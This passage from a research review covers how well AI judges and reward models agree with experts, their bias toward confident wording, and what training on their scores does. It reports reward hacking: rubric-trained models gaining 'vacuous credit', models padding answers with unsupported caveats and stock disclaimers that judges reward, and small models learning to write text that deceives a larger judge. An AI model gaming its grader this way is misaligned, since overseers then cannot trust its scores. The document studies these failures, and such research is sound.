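| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 0.312 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.174 | 0.358 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered critiques much better than Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which did no better than chance. But Flash-Lite had the lower weighted loss, so which model is the better judge depends on the measure used.

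Correlation avoids these problems because it isn't affected by the average or spread of the judge's scores, but that also means it can't show that a judge is too generous.

### The Counterexample Game

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a case it gets wrong. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus proposes that justice is paying back debts, and Socrates asks about someone who lends you a weapon while sane and wants it back after going mad. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models repeat this exercise thousands of times.

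The experiment used 20 concepts, such as friend, game, neighbour and lying. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition of each, for example that a friend is "a person you like who also likes you". One instance of a model described a case that the definition would misclassify, another revised the definition, and the process repeated. Some runs lasted 50 rounds, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash taking turns at random, for a total of 6,000 rounds. Others lasted 10 rounds and used only Claude Opus 4.5, for another 1,200 rounds.

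Opus 4.5 also judged whether the counterexamples were valid. To check its verdicts, Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples that Opus 4.5 had written. On average the humans accepted 32% of them, and Opus 4.5 accepted 60%.

| Comparison | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans (ten pairs) | 57% to 78% | 0.10 to 0.38 |
| One human and Opus 4.5 (five pairs) | 57% to 72% | 0.23 to 0.46 |
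| Majority of humans and Opus 4.5 | 68% | 0.42 |

Opus 4.5 agreed with the human experts at least as well as they agreed with one another, as measured by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Its average kappa with a single expert was 0.33, compared with 0.27 between two experts. The experts did slightly better on simple agreement, matching one another 68% of the time, while Opus matched them 64% of the time. The two measures rank them differently because two people who both reject most counterexamples will often agree by chance. A judge can therefore have a respectable kappa and still accept almost twice as many counterexamples as the experts do.

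Five humans each judged 60 items, giving 300 comparisons with Opus 4.5. They disagreed with it in 108, and in 96 of those Opus 4.5 accepted a counterexample that the human rejected. Opus 4.5's rejections were far more useful than its acceptances, since the humans agreed with 90% of its rejections but only 47% of its acceptances.

Some verdicts were unanimous. One definition of a game was an activity done for fun, and everyone accepted the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. One definition of neighbours was people who live close to each other. Everyone rejected the counterexample of a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away, because two miles can be close in the countryside.

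One counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules, presented as a kind of game. Four of the five humans said it wasn't a game. Opus 4.5 accepted the counterexample and cited developmental psychologists, ordinary usage and game theorists, although game theory is the mathematics of strategic decisions and has little to do with make-believe. Drucker and Mahowald found that Opus 4.5 almost always quoted particular clauses of the definition and sometimes appealed to outside authorities. The humans more often gave a brief intuitive verdict, and they hedged more.

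The five humans also disagreed with each other. One definition of accusing was saying that someone did something wrong, and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three accepted the counterexample, one thought the definition handled the case correctly, and one found the definition ambiguous.

Repeated repair made the definitions longer but not better overall. In the runs with three models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus 4.5's ratings of accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while its ratings of conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The share of counterexamples that Opus 4.5, a lenient judge, rated as valid fell from 48% to 9%. The models still revised the definitions to deal with the invalid ones, often by adding to a list of special cases.

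Showing the models all the earlier objections and repairs made no difference. Some definitions also cycled through the same changes. The requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just know a lot, appeared and disappeared about four times per run. Drucker and Mahowald didn't have humans play the same game, so they can't say whether people would improve a definition over so many quick rounds.

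If an AI judge accepts too many objections and a model revises its answer to meet them, the answer may look careful but contain many needless exceptions. More generally, a model that accommodates every criticism, good or bad, keeps adding qualifications without making its answer more accurate.

An AI judge's leniency can depend on its instructions. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test in which models assess research proposals, Llama 3.3 70B caught 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered unsound and passed all the sound ones. With a stricter prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals and passed 74.4% of the sound ones. The average of the two rates rose from about 53% to 65%, so the stricter prompt seems to have done more than make the model reject proposals indiscriminately.

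### Choosing between research proposals

Experts can also compare two pieces of work as wholes. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety experiments an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each question's proposals. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before these discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

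Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. After they also limited how often any one proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained. They estimated human accuracy at 77% by checking these preferences against scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. A stricter check gave 83%, but it covered only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

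The models scored between about 41% and 60%, where 50% is chance. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was the only one above chance, and only narrowly. Opus 5, the leader on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, scored close to chance. Fable 5 was also the only model that consistently benefited from more reasoning, scoring 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort.

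Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite a warning in the rubric. This consideration drove 42% of the models' justifications when the two proposals came from the same question and 5% when they came from different questions.

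Fable 5 got 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions right. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. Guessing would get about half right, so Fable 5 was probably applying a standard that Baig and colleagues had set aside. When they removed the question from the prompt, the models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

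Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

The human standard has weaknesses too. Researchers had 90 minutes to score the proposals for five questions, about six minutes per proposal, plus an hour for discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

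Judging research resembles judging philosophy in that there is no answer key and people have to weigh different kinds of considerations. When Baig and colleagues analysed transcripts of the discussions, they attributed 21% of the disagreements to different views about how to value or combine importance, tractability and novelty. Philosophers have similar disagreements. But another 23% came from different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and experiments could settle many of those.

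The task in TASTE is also broader than rating a critique in LMCA, because the researcher has to judge which whole proposal is better rather than whether one objection damages one claim. In that respect, TASTE is closer to grading bottom-line answers. A poor score on it is therefore only weak evidence that a model judges philosophical arguments badly, but it does suggest that a high score on LMCA may not carry over to other questions that lack answer keys.

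### Why the results differ

The choice of material probably explains much of the difference between judges' results on LMCA and TASTE. LMCA includes many clearly bad critiques, and models wrote most of them, so a judge can score somewhat better just by recognising their style. That doesn't work in TASTE, because a single model wrote all the proposals. Opus 4.6 also graded and filtered the proposals before the researchers saw any. This removed most of those that looked weak to a language model, so the remaining differences in quality were likely to be ones that language models find hard to see.

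When selecting critiques for LMCA, Cooper and colleagues deliberately included some on which their best AI judges disagreed and some that the judges had wrongly rated highly. A model might therefore do better on an ordinary sample of critiques than its LMCA score suggests.

The tests also use different measures. Drucker and Mahowald counted acceptances in the Counterexample Game, which showed that Opus 4.5 was a lenient judge. They also asked the raters to score the importance of each counterexample from 1 to 5. On this measure, the correlation between Opus 4.5 and the combined human scores was 0.59, higher than between any two of the humans. That figure alone would have made Opus 4.5 look like an excellent judge. LMCA's published scores are correlations, so a model could do well on LMCA and still be as lenient as Opus 4.5 was in the Counterexample Game.

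The human judgements used as the standard also vary in quality. LMCA's raters had a detailed rubric that defines strength and centrality, but no rubric can settle whether make-believe is a game. In both the Counterexample Game and TASTE, the experts' unfiltered judgements often conflicted, which limits how well any judge could match them.

Differences between generations of models can't be the whole explanation, since Opus 5 led the August 2026 index and scored near chance on TASTE in the same month. Anyone using an AI judge for a new kind of philosophical question would have to test it against experts on that kind of question.

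### When AI judges agree with each other

Expert ratings are expensive, so researchers may use a second AI judge to check the first, but it will not catch mistakes that both judges make.

Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence that a verdict is right when the judges tend to make the same errors. Suppose each judge gives the right verdict on 80% of critiques. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68% of critiques and are right in 94% of those cases. If their errors overlap so that both are wrong on 15%, both are right on 75%. They then agree more often, on 90% of critiques, but are right in only 83% of those cases, barely better than one judge alone.

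There are good reasons to expect models to make some of the same errors. They learn from similar text, and a critique that sounds like a familiar objection, as in the Aunt Dahlia case, could mislead several of them in the same way. The Counterexample Game gives an example with two instances of one model. Opus 4.5 wrote all 60 counterexamples that the humans checked, and a separate instance judged them. When that instance accepted a counterexample, the human raters rejected it in 53% of comparisons.

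AI judges that use models from different companies may share fewer errors, but their errors aren't necessarily independent. Researchers can test this on critiques that experts have already rated, by comparing how often two judges are both wrong with how often that would happen if their errors were independent.

Disagreement between AI judges is more informative than agreement. If two judges give opposite verdicts on the same critique, at least one is wrong, so a human should look at it. Cooper and colleagues used AI judges this way when choosing critiques to rate. Emery Cooper also revisited the ratings where she differed most from the strongest AI judges. This finds slips efficiently but misses mistakes she shared with the judges, so the measured agreement between them may be slightly too high.

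## Experiments on hedged and confident wording

A grader that reacts partly to tone can still match experts' scores fairly well, because good answers often sound more confident than bad ones. To measure the effect of tone, researchers write versions of one answer that differ only in how confident they sound. Usually one version contains hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", one is neutral, and one contains boosters, which are words like "certainly" that express more confidence. If the content is the same, a consistent difference in score must come from the wording.

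### Human raters

People can ignore hedges when they are given the right answer. In the human part of *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine people marked answers to factual questions correct or incorrect by comparing them with a reference answer. Each of 100 answers had a confident, a neutral and a hedged version, and three people marked each version. Their marks were right for 87.3% of the confident versions, 87.3% of the neutral ones and 87.0% of the hedged ones.

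Tone matters more when raters have to find the errors themselves. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers instructed language models to write more or less assertively, then asked crowd workers and experts to look for mistakes. Crowd workers overlooked more mistakes in assertive writing, which widened the gap between them and the experts. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined answers that raters had already compared. The raters didn't favor expressions of certainty, but they tended to reject answers with hedges. The answers could differ in more than their wording, so some of the hedged ones may have lost because they were worse.

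A newer experiment suggests that a dislike of hedges can improve people's judgement, but only when the hedges are on wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants decided turn by turn whether to accept an AI partner's work. When the partner hedged only on the turns it got wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of its correct turns hardly changed. When hedges appeared on correct turns, participants' average rating of how likely the work was to be correct fell from 82 to 59 out of 100.

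### AI judges

The 2024 experiment with reference answers also tested five AI judges on 2,000 factual answers. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one model's correct answers in neutral wording, 91.2% with boosters and 73.7% with hedges. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller judge, went from 95.0% in neutral wording to 47.8% with hedges. The judges had the reference answers, so they could have checked the answers they rejected. GPT-4-turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more of the hedged answers.

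Asking for a comparison reduced the effect on GPT-4o. When it had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, hedging only the correct one lowered its accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3%.

Those judges are now old, but newer ones also respond to tone. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) used open-ended answers to job interview questions. Every model it tested scored the confident versions higher, with an average of 3.276 compared with 2.610 for the hedged ones.

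The most thorough recent test, *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), used 504 papers submitted to a large AI conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper once in a confident style and once in a hedged style, with instructions to keep the claims, evidence and length the same. Six AI judges then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

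| Judge | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Tie | Average scores (confident / hedged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 4.7 / 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% | 7.2 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 8.0 / 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 6.1 / 5.3 |

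All six judges preferred the confident versions. The average differences are less than a point, but they matter near a pass mark. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version. Rewriting in itself doesn't explain this, because the judges showed no consistent preference when Opus 5 instead varied features associated with native and non-native English.

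Hedges had more effect than boosters. In a follow-up test with three judges, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three, while removing boosters had a clear effect only on Sonnet 4.6's scores. Compared with the original papers, the hedged versions scored lower with all six judges, and the confident versions scored higher with only two.

The hedged versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, though, compared with 1.5 in the originals, so the experiment gives little evidence about the effect of an occasional "probably". Some of the rewriting also changed the meaning slightly. In a sample passage that Macharla Vasu and colleagues took from their own paper, "evaluate" became "attempt to assess", which a reader could fairly take as a weaker claim.

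Sonnet 4.6 matched human reviewers' scores on the original papers better than the reviewers matched one another (0.882 versus 0.835). It also had the most one-sided preference for confident wording. Good agreement with experts therefore doesn't show that a judge can ignore tone.

The effect of confident wording also depends on how the judge reaches its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive and compared three judging procedures. The probability of a verdict shifted by at most 0.02 under the most resistant procedure and by 0.08 to 0.14 under the least resistant. Newer models alone do not seem to be solving the wider problem of judge bias. Across twelve tests of bias in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), irrelevant changes altered an average of 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for the median 2026 judge, and 8.7 for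 the older GPT-4o.

### Qualifications that raise the score

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges can also reward caution. They took paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked models either to polish them or to revise them to address a reviewer's likely concerns. When asked to address concerns, the models added many qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported. Two AI judges still scored those revisions 0.69 to 1.29 points higher on a 10-point scale, depending on which model had written them.

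The revisions differed in other ways too, so Liao and colleagues had another model delete only the unsupported qualifications. Across 144 pairs, this lowered the overall score by 0.82 points on average. The drop was 0.41 when the deletions removed less than 15% of the words and 1.24 when they removed more than 23%, so some of the drop may be due to lost content or shorter answers.

Two PhD students checked 60 of the added qualifications against the full papers. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. Four other PhD students read polished and revised versions of 20 paragraphs by GPT-6 Astra. This very small group found the revised versions harder to read and their authors less certain, which was the opposite of the AI judges' reaction.

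This result seems to contradict the finding about research papers, though the two experiments mostly added different things. Macharla Vasu and colleagues' hedges made existing sentences more hesitant, while Liao and colleagues' models often added whole statements about what the results did not show. The most likely explanation is that AI judges mark down a hesitant tone and reward an explicit limitation, even when a careful reader would learn nothing from it. If so, a model could score well by stating its main claim firmly and adding a few routine limitations at the end.

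### Reward models

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model also scored hedged statements lowest, with an average of −1.86, compared with 0.82 for statements with boosters and 4.03 for plain statements. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers. The reward models rated the version with the higher confidence score more highly, whether the answer was good or bad.

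In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available, on questions about knowledge, common sense and mathematics. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. When only the correct answer had this hedge, the models' accuracy at preferring it to the wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

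Some preference for direct wording is reasonable. Fein and colleagues' ideal grader would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. The clearest failure is therefore that all five models ranked direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the models. A reward model represents each answer internally as a list of numbers, h, before it computes a score. The researchers averaged h over hedged answers and over direct ones, then scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get a direction, p. They then replaced h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the part of h that lies along p.

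After this change, the models still preferred direct wording on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, but preferred hedged wording where they had not. Their accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. But the direction was found using a hedge that gave no reason for doubt, so the result doesn't show how the change affects hedges that give one.

How much a reward model penalizes hedging also depends on the comparisons it was trained on. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the correlation between a reward model's preferences and the difference in hedging between two answers was only 0.07. It rose to 0.26 after further training on pairs in which the preferred answer tended to be longer and more hedged.

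### Length and balance

Hedging usually makes an answer longer, so a grader's response to length can look like a response to confidence. Fein and colleagues tested length separately by having a model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model scored the correct answer above a wrong one more often when the correct answer was long. Several newer models did so less often, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one, probably because their developers had tried to remove the old preference for length.

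Length can also affect AI judges of open-ended work, and Nagl reports that in law they tend to favor long answers. But a simple penalty for length may remove hedges, which are among the easiest words to cut. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this happens and leaves a more confident answer, although it didn't test this step directly.

None of these experiments varied balance separately. An answer that presents both sides tends to be longer and more hedged than one that argues for a view, and may leave out a verdict. A grader who likes it could be responding to any of these features.

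### What an unprompted hedge tells a grader

A grader can reasonably treat hedges as a sign of guessing only if models hedge more when they are likely to be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five open-weight models with 142 factual questions, without asking the models to state their confidence. Each question appeared once in full and once with a crucial detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

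The models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of correct ones, a difference too small to be much use to a grader. More than a third of the hedged answers were correct. Suppose a grader picked one wrong and one correct answer at random and guessed that the less confident one was wrong, tossing a coin if they sounded equally confident. The guess would be right about 56% of the time.

A useful hedge on the incomplete questions would have stated what the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. The models answered about two-thirds of these questions, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, yet only 27 of 471 answers included such a hedge. Unlike "I think", a phrase such as "Assuming you mean Geronimo" would have shown the reader exactly what to check.

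These models were told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. Hedges were also hard to recognise consistently. When the two raters first coded the answers for confidence, their Cohen's kappa was 0.498, and they agreed completely only after rereading the definitions and coding the answers again.

### Informative and empty hedges

On a factual question, experimenters can use the answer key to tell which hedges are unnecessary. The first prime number above 50 is 53, so "I'm not sure, but 53" would be a better answer if it were just "53". Experimenters can therefore treat a large penalty for hedging a correct answer as a bias.

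On an open question, "probably" may be part of the correct answer. If the arguments make compatibilism only somewhat more likely than its rivals, a grader that scores "determinism doesn't rule out free choice" above "determinism probably doesn't rule out free choice" rewards overconfidence, and a grader that scores them equally misses a real difference. The right score for a hedge depends on how strong the arguments are, so equal scores no longer show that a grader is good. LMCA's raters can disregard asserted confidence when they score the strength of an objection, but in a whole answer the confidence is part of the claim.

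An **informative hedge** states where an argument is weak or what would make its conclusion false. The qualified answer about free will ends with one: "This answer fails if freedom also requires her to be the ultimate source of those reasons." An **empty hedge** only makes an answer sound less confident. The bland answer's "thoughtful people have reached different conclusions" is an empty hedge that would fit almost any other philosophical question.

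A specific hedge can still be uninformative if the limitation it states is false or already clear from the answer. Most of the qualifications that Liao and colleagues' annotators checked only repeated what the answer had already made clear. A grader therefore has to understand the argument to tell whether a hedge is informative, and can't rely on counting words like "may".

"Probably" tells readers how sure the writer is, but not why, and readers interpret such words differently. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 ratings of how confident hedged sentences sounded. Only 12,762 fell within one standard deviation of the most careful workers' average for the intended level of confidence. Some of the other ratings came from careless workers, but many probably reflect real differences in interpretation.

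AI-written text may contain many empty hedges. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) separated genuine signs of uncertainty from performed ones, and found that performed ones were about twice as dense in AI text as in text by human experts or non-experts. A grader that marked down every hedge would often be right, but it would also mark down the sentence that makes a qualified answer better than a plain assertion of the same view.

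Experiments so far show that AI judges and reward models respond to confident wording. They don't establish how large the effect would be on philosophical answers or whether it would always favor confidence, since Liao and colleagues found the reverse for explicit limitations. No published experiment appears to vary the confidence expressed in answers to philosophical questions. Law has a similar gap, since Nagl found no automatic grader tested on defensible alternative solutions.

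### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would vary the tone of an answer separately from the limitations it states. The first set of versions could be based on the qualified answer about free will. The plain version would omit "probably" and the final sentence, and each of the other versions would make one change to the plain version. The four added sentences below are all 16 words long, so length can't explain a difference in grades between the versions that use them.

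| Change to the plain version | What a good grader should do |
|---|---|
| Insert "probably" in the first sentence | Raise or lower the score slightly, depending on how strong the argument is |
| Insert "clearly" in the first sentence | Lower the score if the argument doesn't justify it |
| Add "This answer fails if freedom also requires her to be the ultimate source of those reasons." | Raise the score |
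| Add "Of course, this is a difficult question, and thoughtful people may see the matter quite differently." | Not raise the score |
| Add "This answer fails if physicists one day discover that determinism is true of the whole universe." | Lower the score, because the answer is about what follows if determinism is true |
| Add "Philosophers have written about free will and determinism for many centuries and in many different countries." | Not raise the score |

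The false limitation about physicists is the most revealing test, because a grader that rewards it as much as the true one is giving credit for stating a limitation without checking whether it applies.

The other two sample answers would show whether tone can hide a lack of content. An editor could make the bland answer sound confident by changing "Much may depend" to "Everything depends", and its score should stay low. In the overreaching answer, the editor could change the conclusion to "free will may be an illusion" but leave the false claim about physics as it is, since hedging that claim would partly correct it and justify a higher score. If softening the conclusion alone raised the score close to that of the qualified answer, the grader would be giving too much credit for a modest tone.

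Balance should be tested separately. The editor could add a fair account of the incompatibilist's argument to the plain version, then produce each of the two texts with and without the verdict. A grader who values fairness would prefer the text with the added account, whether or not it contains a verdict. A grader who prefers the answers without a verdict is rewarding blandness.

People should make these edits by hand, since a language model may change the certainty of a claim even when asked only to paraphrase it. A separate group could then compare pairs of versions in random order and pick the one that sounds more confident, as participants did in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026). To choose the hedges, researchers could follow *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which records both the average confidence a phrase conveys and how much readings of it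 vary. Those readings came from language models, so this experiment would need human ones.

The graders should include compatibilist and incompatibilist philosophers, lay readers, AI judges and reward models. Each person should see only one version of an answer, so that nobody can guess what the experiment is about. Before the grading, other philosophers would have to decide which limitations are true and how strong each argument is. They would sometimes disagree, so the cleanest results would come from the answers they agreed on.

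The experiment would need more than one question about free will, but 100 answers could be enough. Four of the six judges in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study varied by about 0.5 points when they reviewed the same paper repeatedly. With that much noise, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If a change in wording had a similar effect on each answer, 100 answers would give its average effect a margin of error of about 0.14 points, small enough to detect most of the differences those judges showed. An experiment with human graders would need a larger sample, because the two scores would come from different people.

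## What training on a grader's scores does to answers

A grader that is good enough to rank models may be a bad one to train them on. When researchers compare finished answers, nobody has written those answers to score well with the grader. Training changes a model's answers in whatever direction raises the score, which can mean answers the grader overrates as well as better ones.

Suppose a grader marks 995 of 1,000 answers correctly but gives its highest marks to five worthless ones. Those five would hardly affect a comparison between models. But a model trained to get the highest possible score would learn to write answers like them.

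### From a small bias to a large change

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train a model on a grader's scores. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the grader scores each one. The training software then adjusts the model to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The process repeats with new questions, often hundreds of times.

If the grader slightly favors confident wording, as many untrained graders do, then among answers of about equal quality, the overconfident ones will score higher a little more often, and the model will write slightly more of them in the next round. If 10% of its answers overstate their conclusions at the start, and each round multiplies the odds of overstatement by 1.1, then 93% will after 50 rounds. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that training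 can amplify even small systematic biases in this way.

The score used in training can't reveal the problem, because it rises whether or not the answers get better. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) therefore rescored the answers with two AI judges that had played no part in the training, and the gains also appeared in those judges' scores.

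### Weak graders and incomplete rubrics

The gains often don't carry over. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria, and an AI judge decided which criteria an answer met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. As a check, a panel of three leading models applied the same rubrics.

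Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria. Every 25 steps of training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just started to credit. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

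The mistaken credits fell into three groups of similar size. Sometimes the answer met only part of a criterion, sometimes the judge read something into the answer that wasn't there, and sometimes the answer was merely on the right topic. A judge using a philosophical rubric could make the same errors. If a criterion required an answer to state the strongest objection and reply to it, a careless judge might give full credit for stating the objection alone. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports the same problem in medical tasks and calls it "vacuous credit".

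A stronger judge didn't fix faults in the rubrics. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the medical answers of the model trained with that judge on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

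Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. A model trained on such a rubric can add bland stock disclaimers and extra claims, some of which will be wrong. MoReBench's lists of moral considerations also reward coverage, so training on them might have a similar effect.

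*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. An untrained model's cautious answers scored 54.1 for appropriateness but 26.6 for covering what the question required. Training on rubrics raised coverage to 32.1 and cut appropriateness to 26.0. A revised kind of rubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 without lowering coverage.

Testing a judge beforehand may not show how well it will work when models are trained on its scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught small AI judges to imitate a larger one, then trained other models on the small judges' scores. The small judges that reasoned before scoring differed fairly little from those that scored immediately in how closely they matched the larger judge.

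Models trained on the scores of judges that didn't reason kept earning higher scores from those judges, but the larger judge began to give them lower scores. Models trained on the scores of reasoning judges earned very high scores from the larger judge too, but only because they had learned to write text that deceived it. One of these models, with just 8 billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a public test of creative writing. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, judged those comparisons.

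### Training a model on its own moral arguments

The experiment closest to philosophy, in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), tested whether rewarding a model for arguing well about moral dilemmas would also improve its moral judgements.

The dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. Gemma-4 31B extracted 185 conflicts between two duties and translated each into logical formulas. To rule out easy compromises, a program then checked that a character could fulfil either duty but not both. 156 dilemmas passed. The check couldn't determine which duty mattered more. The model in training, the smaller Gemma-4 4B, argued each dilemma from five assigned viewpoints: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory.

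For each of the resulting 780 prompts, the model wrote eight answers. It then acted as its own judge and compared all 28 pairs, each in both orders. Its instructions listed 15 dimensions of argument quality:

- four for logic, such as whether the premises are relevant and sufficient
- six for rhetoric, including clarity, credibility and emotional appeal
- four for dialectic, such as whether the argument rebuts foreseeable objections
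- one for overall quality.

The judge considered all 15 in its reasoning but gave only four verdicts, on logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality. Only the overall verdict affected the reward. If the judge's preference changed with the order of the answers, the pair counted as a tie.

The researchers then gave each answer a strength, s, that best fitted the verdicts according to the formula

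P(answer i beats answer j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν·e^(sⱼ)).

The number ν is greater than 1, which allows ties. If ν were 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time. An answer's reward was its strength, minus a penalty if it was longer than the average of the eight answers. Training made an answer more likely if its reward was above the average reward of the other seven.

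This judge was reasonable by the usual standards. Before training, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested it on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that crowd workers had rated. For about two-thirds of the pairs, it chose the same argument whichever order the two were shown in. In 78.5% of those, it chose the one people had rated higher, and this rose to 93.3% where people's preference was strongest.

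On its second pass through the same dilemmas in training, the model used "must" and "should" more often, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. The use of "must" and "should" rose by 1.01 standard deviations, or by 0.26 after allowing for longer answers. The reward rose more with these words than with any other feature the researchers measured, but by only 0.12 for each standard deviation in their use. Words like "may" and "might" also became more common overall, so the model hadn't simply stopped hedging.

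The answers grew from an average of 780 words to 1,078 despite the penalty for length. The penalty compared each answer only with the seven written alongside it, so it couldn't stop them all from growing together.

The researchers then tested the model on ambiguous moral choices, everyday requests for advice and fables:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options are in reverse order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
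| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model had become more decisive. It gave more direct advice, and the order of the options affected its answers less. But it was still about as likely to tell each side in a conflict that they were right, and it accepted the user's framing slightly more often. If someone asked it whether to abolish prisons "since physics has proved that nobody acts freely", it might argue firmly for a verdict without questioning that claim. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to start from the user's premises because they are the most readily available, but they haven't tested this explanation.

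The figures for framing and indirect advice come from the model's assessments of its own replies. Gemma-4 31B's assessments confirmed the direction of both changes, but they put the untrained model's rate of accepting the user's framing at 54.3%, so the exact rates are unreliable. Two further training runs showed the same divergence between consistency and judgement. One used AI-written dilemmas, and the other also trained the reasoning the model writes before its answer, which the main run had left out.

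Nobody outside the training process rated the trained model's arguments, so no independent evidence shows that they improved. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that no human rated them. The fable test had an answer key, but it measured whether the model understood a story's moral, not how well it argued. The experiment used one small model and ran each version of the training once. Since the model always judged itself, the results don't show whether a separate judge would have had the same effect.

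### An experiment that experts checked

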